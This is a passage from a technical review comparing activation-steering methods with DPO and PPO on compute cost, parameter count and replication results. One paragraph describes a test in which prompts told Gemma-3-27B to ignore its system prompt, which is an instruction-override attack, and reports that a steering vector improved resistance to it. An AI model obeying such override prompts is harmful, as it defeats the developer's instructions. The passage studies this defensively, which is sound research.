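The measured slowdown is always larger than the calculated one. The gradient steps have to run one after another, and each has fixed overheads that an operation count leaves out. RE-Control may also write longer responses. The timings are noisy too. On Falcon, adding a fixed vector appeared to make generation 16% faster, which cannot be a real speedup.

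Kong and colleagues write that the gap to the base model becomes negligible at a batch size of 32, but these hours were also measured at that batch size. RE-Control compares better with other methods that work during generation, which are far slower. Controlled decoding, which uses reward estimates to choose between candidate tokens, took 32 to 47 hours on Vicuna and HH-RLHF.

### When DPO becomes cheaper

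DPO costs more to train but adds nothing per token once the adapter is part of the weights. If $C_{\text{DPO}}$ is the compute for the DPO run and $C_V$ the compute for obtaining the value network, DPO becomes cheaper after

$$t^* = \frac{C_{\text{DPO}} - C_V}{4kp}$$

generated tokens. Both groups ran DPO for up to 10,000 steps of 16 pairs, or 160,000 pairs. Each response costs $4N$ operations per token for training and $2N$ for the reference model. If a prompt and response together average 300 tokens, which is an assumption, the run takes

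$$C_{\text{DPO}} = 160{,}000 \times 2 \times 300 \times 6N \approx 4 \times 10^{18}$$

operations. If the value network were free, DPO would overtake Pref-CTRL after about 300 million tokens, or 1.2 million responses of 256 tokens. With RE-Control's 30 steps on Vicuna, the figure would be about a billion tokens.

But training the value network also takes compute. Kong and colleagues had the language model write a response to each training prompt, scored the responses with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, and trained the value network for 100 epochs. Together, these steps take roughly $1.8 \times 10^{18}$ operations, which lowers RE-Control's break-even point to about 560 million tokens.

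Pref-CTRL's margin and regularising losses also require the language model to process the preferred and rejected responses, and the method's reward model has 13 billion parameters. If Ashrafi and colleagues used all of HH-RLHF's training prompts, preparing the value network took nearly as much compute as the DPO run. DPO would then use less compute overall after about 40 million tokens, or 160,000 responses, which a busy service could generate in a day.

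The comparison favours DPO even more when measured in hours instead of operations. On SHP, RE-Control added 0.08 hours to a run of 1,000 prompts with at most 128 new tokens each, or at least 0.6 hours per million tokens. A DPO run of $4 \times 10^{18}$ operations would take about nine hours on an A100 GPU working at 40% of its peak speed. If the reported times are for one GPU, DPO takes less total time once about 14 million tokens have been generated, even if training RE-Control's value network took no time. Hours favour DPO more because generation in these experiments used only about 1% of the GPU's arithmetic capacity, far below the 40% assumed for training.

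For the same reason, the value network may take longer to prepare than the DPO model. At the reported speed for unmodified Vicuna on SHP, generating 160,000 responses would take about 21 hours. Faster inference software would shorten this considerably, but training a small network can still require a lot of computation with a large one. Storing the hidden states of those responses for repeated training would also take up to 168 gigabytes of disk space.

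Kong and colleagues claim that RE-Control needs significantly fewer resources than fine-tuning. This is convincing for PPO, which also has to generate and score responses and then has to update the language model. RE-Control mainly saves memory compared with DPO, because it never backpropagates through the language model. They accept that fine-tuning remains preferable for users who need real-time responses.

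### PaLRS and the cost of its search

PaLRS has the largest reported saving. La Cava and Tagarelli report that it aligned Llama 8B in about 25 seconds, while DPO took 2,444 seconds. That made PaLRS 98 times as fast as DPO and 57 times as fast as SimPO.

Much of this gap may come from the amount of data. PaLRS used 100 preference pairs, while the DPO runs used 100, 1,000 or 10,000. The text does not say how many pairs the 2,444-second DPO run used. If it used 10,000, DPO took 0.24 seconds per pair, about the same as the 0.25 seconds PaLRS took.

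PaLRS would still need less compute than DPO with the same data. It processes each response once, at $2N$ operations per token. DPO with 100 pairs makes three passes at up to $6N$ per token with LoRA, which is up to nine times as much compute. The DPO batch sizes also imply that training ran on eight GPUs, so the 2,444 seconds of DPO training amount to 5.4 GPU-hours. If PaLRS ran on a single GPU, comparing running times in seconds understates its advantage.

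The 25 seconds almost certainly exclude the grid search. La Cava and Tagarelli describe them as the time for learning the aligned model, and elsewhere attribute the speed to the single forward pass that creates the vector. The grid search requires more than one pass, because the steered model has to write answers to test problems for every combination of seed and steering strength.

If testing each combination of seed and strength on 100 problems takes one minute, about 40 combinations, such as eight seeds with five strengths each, would use up the 2,419 seconds saved over DPO. The size of the real search is unknown, so the true saving is also unknown. A user who fixed the seed in advance and tested five strengths would keep most of the saving.

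A proper search for DPO would take a lot of compute too, because each new learning rate or $\beta$ means training the model again. Changing the strength of a steering vector only requires generating new text. Zhang and colleagues traced CAST's whole curve of reward against KL divergence from one set of trained controllers, while a similar curve for DPO would need a training run for each value of $\beta$.

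### CAST's scan and its unused controllers

Zhang and colleagues report CAST's resource use in more detail than the other groups do, and they count its search among the resources needed to obtain the controllers.

| Task and model | Heads trained → used | Numbers in final controllers | Training pairs | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConFiQA, Llama-3-8B or Qwen2-7B | 8 → 8 | 1,024 | 240 | 2 |
| IMDb, GPT-2-large, supporting heads only | 8 → 4 | 256 | 1,024 | 1 |
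| TL;DR, GPT-J-6B | 16 → 8 | 16,384 | 8,192 | 1 |
| TL;DR, LION-Llama-3-8B | 16 → 8 | 8,192 | 8,192 | 1 |

The scan for attention heads runs before any training. On ConFiQA with Llama-3-8B, it covers the intact model, 32 versions with one layer removed and up to 256 with one head removed, for a total of up to 289. Scoring two answers to each of 300 questions with every version takes up to about 173,000 forward passes.

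Training the controllers after the scan takes the equivalent of roughly 6,000 passes, so the scan takes about 30 times as much compute as the training. One epoch of DPO with LoRA would need about 29,000 pairs of similar length to use as much compute as the scan. A careful implementation could roughly halve the scan's compute by reusing the layers below each removed component. On IMDb, the scan is slower for its size because the model has to write a new review each time the scan removes a component.

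In summarisation, the bottleneck is instead training the candidate controllers. Zhang and colleagues trained each of the 16 candidates on all 8,192 pairs, while one epoch of DPO would pass through the data only once. CAST can share the reference scores between controllers and stop each backward pass early, but its training would still use about eight times as much compute as that DPO run. Auditing the 16 heads then required 3,840 summaries and 7,680 verdicts from the judge.

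For IMDb, they also measured GPU time. On an H100, everything before the final test took 2,448 seconds (about 41 minutes) for CAST, compared with 2,343 for BiPO and 2,410 for LoReFT. CAST used that time to produce 256 numbers for a model with less than a billion parameters. They give no training time for the released DPO models, so the experiments can't show whether CAST used less compute than DPO.

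### Equally small changes to the weights

CAST's parameter count is very low, but training a model's weights can require just as few parameters. Let $P$ be the matrix that writes an attention head's output $h$ into the residual stream. When CAST's low-rank controller edits every token, the result is

$$P\left(h + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{k}}\,BAh\right) = \left(P + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{k}}\,PBA\right)h$$

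The right-hand side is an ordinary head with a low-rank change to its weight matrix, so this form of CAST is both a hidden-state edit and a small weight adapter. Similarly, the fixed vector that PaLRS and BiPO add to every token is a bias term that a developer could build into the model. The equivalence does not hold when CAST edits only the prompt, because that edit stops when the model starts writing, or for RE-Control, whose shift is a nonlinear function of the hidden state.

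LoRA adapters can also be this small. A rank-1 adapter on a single 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 8,192 parameters, the same number as the LION controllers. The 13-parameter weight update from Morris and colleagues is about a twentieth the size of CAST's smallest controller.

Morris and colleagues did not test DPO, and none of the comparisons with hidden-state methods lists a DPO adapter smaller than rank 8, so it is unknown how much of CAST's parameter saving DPO could match. Researchers could find out with little compute by training a rank-1 adapter with DPO on CAST's 8,192 summarisation pairs.

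### Switching, storing and learning from few pairs

Small edits take less storage even when they don't save training compute. A 4,096-entry vector takes eight kilobytes at 16 bits per number, while a rank-16 LoRA adapter like the one counted above takes 17 megabytes. For 1,000 users with different preferences, the vectors would take eight megabytes and the adapters 17 gigabytes, which is more than the model itself takes. RE-Control's value networks would take 67 gigabytes for the same number of users.

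La Cava and Tagarelli make a related argument that a user can keep several PaLRS vectors and apply whichever one a task needs, rather than keep a separate checkpoint for each preference. This argument is fair against full fine-tuning but weaker against LoRA, because a user can also switch an unmerged adapter on and off or scale its effect. The remaining advantage of vectors over adapters is that they are smaller and simpler to apply, which matters most to someone who has to keep thousands of them ready in GPU memory.

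Needing few preference pairs could save more money than any reduction in compute. AlpacaEval's human labels reportedly cost about $300 per 1,000 examples. At that rate, 100 new pairs would cost $30 and 10,000 would cost $3,000, while renting the 5.4 GPU-hours for DPO on Llama 8B would probably cost only a few dollars. Someone collecting new preferences in a specialised field such as medicine, where labels cost more, would therefore save mostly on labelling by using PaLRS. The saving depends on how many more labelled examples they need to choose a steering strength and check the result.

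## Who has re-run the comparisons

Only one of the reported comparisons with DPO, the one for RE-Control, has been repeated by another research group, which got the opposite result. A limited search found no repeat of either comparison with PPO. Most other re-runs test whether BiPO or LoReFT can insert a single concept into a model's answers, which is a different task from preference alignment.

### Ways to re-run a method

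Running the released code is the simplest way to check a paper's results. It shows whether the code works and roughly reproduces the published numbers, and it exposes steps that the paper left out. But it also repeats any mistakes, so if the original researchers chose a setting by its score on the test questions, rerunning the code with that setting will produce the same inflated score.

Writing new code from the paper's description avoids the original code's bugs and tests whether the method works without undocumented choices in that code. A poor result is harder to interpret, because the new code may have its own bugs or follow a different reading of an ambiguous passage. For instance, someone re-implementing PaLRS would have to choose between two forms of its selection rule that can pick different layers.

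Many re-runs come from researchers who need a baseline for a new method. They often add new models and datasets, but they have a reason to tune their own method more carefully than the older one. DPO may have been tuned less carefully in the original papers for the same reason.

A neutral study, run by people with no method of their own in the comparison, removes that incentive. Its results can still mislead if it spreads a small tuning budget over many methods or tests them all on a task that some weren't designed for.

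### The colleague's check of RAHF

Liu et al. asked a colleague who didn't know RAHF to install and test it, and they report that the results were "almost identical" to their own. They give no figures and don't say which model, variant or benchmark the colleague used. This is some evidence that the code runs and that its results are fairly stable. The statement mentions only a test of RAHF, so it is not evidence about the comparison with PPO or DPO. Reproducing RAHF's scores exactly would not fix the weak PPO baseline in the original comparison.

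The public code includes the data splits, but its documentation lists scripts for RAHF's training stages and none for the PPO or DPO baselines. Anyone repeating the experiment would have to rebuild those baselines from the paper, which is unclear about the model DPO started from.

A limited search found no later paper that runs RAHF. Kong et al., Ashrafi et al. and Zhang et al. all cite it but compare their own methods with other methods. Kong et al. call it "notably more complex" than their approach because it needs two rounds of fine-tuning, which may be one reason these papers don't use it as a baseline.

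### RE-Control with different settings and judges

Ashrafi and colleagues ran RE-Control from its official code as the main baseline for Pref-CTRL. Their tests overlap with the original ones for Vicuna-7B on HH-RLHF and SHP, but they changed several settings.

| Vicuna-7B | Kong and colleagues | Ashrafi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient steps per token, HH-RLHF / SHP | 30 / 50 | 100 / 100 |
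| Value network training | 100 epochs at $10^{-4}$ | 50 epochs at $10^{-5}$ |
| Longest response | 128 tokens | 256 tokens |
| DPO learning rate | $10^{-6}$ | $5 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| Judge | GPT-4 | Llama / DeepSeek / GPT-5.1 |
| RE-Control win rate, HH-RLHF | 75.6 | 81.9 / 85.4 / 73.3 |
| RE-Control win rate, SHP | 58.0 | 66.8 / 66.7 / 53.5 |
| Diversity on HH-RLHF, RE-Control / DPO | 0.824 / 0.807 | 0.72 / 0.71 |

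With GPT-5.1 as the judge, the re-run scores 2.3 points below the original on HH-RLHF and 4.5 points below it on SHP. Kong and colleagues judged 300 HH-RLHF prompts and Ashrafi and colleagues judged 1,000, which gives a 95% interval of about 5.6 points either way, so the HH-RLHF gap is well within sampling error. But with the Llama and DeepSeek judges, the re-run scores six to ten points above the original on both datasets.

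All three judges scored the same responses, but RE-Control's win rate varied by 12 points on HH-RLHF and 13 on SHP depending on the judge. That is more than any gap between the re-run and the original, so the win rates can't show whether the re-run matched the original performance. The average rewards on HH-RLHF aren't comparable either, because the two groups used different reward models there.

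Diversity, which measures how little a response repeats itself, doesn't depend on a judge. It fell by about 0.10 for both RE-Control and DPO, so the likely cause is something that affected both methods, such as the higher length limit, which gives a model more room to repeat itself.

Ranking the methods under a single judge is more informative than comparing win rates across judges. Kong and colleagues found that RE-Control outperformed DPO. In the re-run, DPO had a higher win rate than RE-Control in 11 of 12 combinations of dataset, model and judge, all except Hermes on HH-RLHF with the DeepSeek judge.

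A stronger DPO baseline could explain the reversal. Ashrafi and colleagues trained DPO at five times the original learning rate, with the same LoRA rank, $\beta$, maximum number of steps and pairs per step. This fits the suspicion that the original DPO model had learned too little.

But RE-Control may also have got weaker at 100 gradient steps. Kong and colleagues had used validation data to choose 30 and 50 steps, and they warn that too many steps can raise the predicted reward while making the text worse. At 100 steps, RE-Control's coherence on HH-RLHF with Vicuna was 0.54, against 0.55 for DPO, so the text had not collapsed, though a smaller loss of quality is possible. Ashrafi and colleagues published a test of different step counts only for Pref-CTRL, using Hermes on HH-RLHF.

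The change of judge may also be a cause. A researcher could separate these explanations by running RE-Control at 30 and 100 steps, training DPO at both learning rates and having one judge score all four models.

Ashrafi and colleagues did not run PPO, and the "CAST" among their baselines is not the method from Zhang and colleagues.

### BiPO on Gemini

Google's Gemini 1.5 models are probably the largest on which anyone has reported testing BiPO. Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja did the work at Google DeepMind and published it in 2025. They wanted to know whether steering could make Gemini more truthful, and they had no rival method to promote. They trained vectors on 256 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA and compared them with two simpler approaches: putting the same questions and answers in the prompt, and training a rank-1 LoRA adapter.

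On the first version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, BiPO raised accuracy by 16 points, LoRA by 17.8 and prompting by only 4. After Google updated the models, BiPO raised accuracy from 75% to 92.6%, a slightly larger gain than before. But prompting had improved far more and reached 95%, and LoRA reached at least 95%. Turner and Kurzeja called the result "largely negative" and ended the project.

With 256 validation questions, the 2.4-point gap between BiPO and prompting is within sampling error, so BiPO didn't beat the simpler method but didn't clearly lose to it either. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* cites this work as evidence that BiPO is less effective on production-sized models. The multiple-choice results only partly support that claim, since BiPO's gain held up there. The free-form results support it more strongly. Before the update, the steered model won 56.6% of comparisons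 with the unsteered one, but after the update, steering made the answers slightly worse.

The project also found an error in its own earlier results. The vectors had seemed to help the model recognise made-up answers in HaluEval, another test, but the correct and incorrect labels had been swapped in the data. With the labels fixed, the vectors at best left performance unchanged.

Turner and Kurzeja also found that an ordinary DPO loss worked about as well as BiPO's two-directional one. They used both losses to train steering vectors, so the test doesn't compare BiPO with using DPO to change a model's weights.

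### Single concepts in AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning on a much larger scale. The task was to make a model mention a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while answering an unrelated instruction. The study tested 500 concepts at each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. The concepts came from descriptions of features found by sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break a hidden state into many features, only a few of which are active at once.

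Each concept had 144 training examples, half with the concept and half without. For the test, Wu and colleagues took ten AlpacaEval instructions per concept, used five to pick the best of 14 steering strengths and scored the other five. A model judge gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept ($c$), for following the instruction ($i$) and for fluency ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

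$$S = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

The overall score is zero if any of the three ratings is zero. An answer rated 1 for the concept and 2 for each of the others gets 1.5, while a fluent and helpful answer that leaves out the concept gets 0. Someone who asked for a recipe would presumably prefer the second answer, so this test does not measure alignment with general preferences.

BiPO wasn't in the original benchmark. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* added it, along with a new loss called reference-free preference steering (RePS). The paper builds 72 preference pairs per concept, in which the "preferred" response $y_c$ contains the concept and the other, $y$, does not. When the edit is on, RePS applies the usual $-\log\sigma$ loss to

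$$\Delta^{+} = \frac{\beta^{+}}{|y_c|}\log p_\Phi(y_c \mid x) - \frac{1}{|y|}\log p_\Phi(y \mid x), \qquad \beta^{+} = \max\big(\log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y_c \mid x),\, 1\big)$$

Here $p_\Phi$ is the edited model, $p$ the original, and $|y|$ the response's length in tokens. If the original model gives the ordinary response a log-probability of −40 and the response with the concept −60, then $\beta^{+}$ is 20. The loss favours the concept more strongly when it is less natural in that answer. BiPO instead measures both responses relative to the original model. A second term in RePS trains the model to favour the ordinary response when the edit removes the concept's direction from the hidden state.

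The table gives scores from both papers. The last four rows are from the RePS paper, and the rest are from AxBench.

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT, SFT loss | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA, SFT loss | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Difference of averages | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
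| Vector, SFT loss | 0.072 | 0.001 | 0.024 | 0.008 |
| Vector, SFT loss (later paper) | 0.663 | 0.568 | 0.788 | 0.580 |
| Vector, BiPO loss | 0.199 | 0.173 | 0.217 | 0.179 |
| Vector, RePS loss | 0.756 | 0.606 | 0.892 | 0.624 |
| LoReFT, BiPO loss | 0.077 | 0.067 | 0.075 | 0.084 |

Neither AxBench nor the RePS paper trains a model with PPO or DPO. AxBench's fine-tuning baselines all use the SFT loss on responses that contain the concept. The RePS paper refers readers to the BiPO paper for a comparison with DPO. These scores therefore can't show whether a hidden-state method matches DPO.

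BiPO's low scores also call for some caution. The RePS paper gave each combination of loss and edit the same number of tuning runs, 72 on these models, which is fairer than most of the comparisons with DPO. But its formula samples BiPO's direction coefficient uniformly between −1 and 1, whereas Cao and colleagues used only −1 and 1 themselves. Taken literally, the formula halves the average size of the shift during training. The paper's conclusion also claims a win over BiPO on four model sizes, but its results include BiPO scores for only the 2B and 9B models.

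In the two rows for a vector trained with the SFT loss, the average rises from 0.03 in the first paper to 0.65 in the second, although the models, the type of edit and the basic loss are the same. The later paper varied the steering strength during training and reports that this made training and tuning much easier. If a change in training can raise a score that far, a single poor result for BiPO may also be due more to the implementation than to the method.

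LoReFT's good result is not independent, because all seven people who wrote *ReFT*, the paper that introduced it, are among the eight who wrote AxBench. *ReFT*'s first author also co-led the RePS work. The result didn't carry over to larger models. On Gemma-3-27B, LoReFT with the SFT loss scored 0.129, compared with 1.228 for a simple vector and 1.547 for prompting. The RePS paper suggests that a more thorough search of the settings might have helped LoReFT.

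Steering did better when a user tried to talk the model out of a rule. In one test, prompts told Gemma-3-27B to ignore its system prompt, the developer's standing instructions. The score combined a code-based check of the rule with a model judge's ratings for instruction following and fluency. It was 0.275 with the rule placed before the user's message, 0.135 with the rule placed after it, and 0.734 with a RePS vector enforcing the rule. The test covered 20 simple rules and had no DPO baseline. Still, resistance to this kind of attack could be an advantage for hidden-state methods, and none of their comparisons with DPO measures it.

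### Which audits apply to preference alignment

AxBench's ranking of methods applies mainly to single concepts and may depend on which concepts were chosen. Wu and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders did worse than simply subtracting average hidden states, but they blamed this partly on poor feature labels. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), a reply to AxBench, uses AxBench's ratings on Gemma-2-9B with data from several Stack Exchange forums, and argues that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines. Neither result is much evidence about PaLRS, which also subtracts averages but uses responses that differ in correctness rather than in whether they mention a concept.

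In AxBench, Wu and colleagues also found that instruction-following scores fell as they increased the steering strength, for every steering method they tested. A preference method that relies on a strong edit could have the same problem, so researchers should measure instruction following at the strength they plan to use.

SteeringSafety, a 2025 benchmark from Siu and colleagues, is closer to preference alignment because it measures side effects on safety, but it has no DPO baseline either. A neutral test of the claims about DPO would require training DPO and several hidden-state methods from the same checkpoint, on the same preference pairs and with equal tuning. No such study appears to exist.

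### Re-runs by method

BiPO and LoReFT had no original comparison with DPO to repeat, so the table lists the one by Zhang and colleagues as a first comparison.

| Method | Who re-ran it | On what | Comparison with RLHF or DPO repeated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAHF | A colleague of Liu and colleagues | Not stated | No |
| PaLRS | Nobody known | – | No |
| RE-Control | Ashrafi and colleagues, with the official code | HH-RLHF and SHP, on Vicuna-7B and Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B | DPO: yes, and the result reversed. PPO: no |
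| Pref-CTRL | Nobody known | – | No |
| BiPO | *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* | Single concepts, on Gemma-2-2B and 9B | No |
| BiPO | Turner and Kurzeja | TruthfulQA, on Gemini 1.5 | No |
| BiPO and LoReFT | Zhang and colleagues, with the released code | ConFiQA, TL;DR and IMDb | First comparison with DPO |
| LoReFT | Wu and colleagues, including all of its original authors | Single concepts, on Gemma-2-2B and 9B | No |
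| LoReFT | *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, with some of the same authors | Single concepts, on Gemma models from 2B to 27B | No |
| CAST | Nobody known | – | No |
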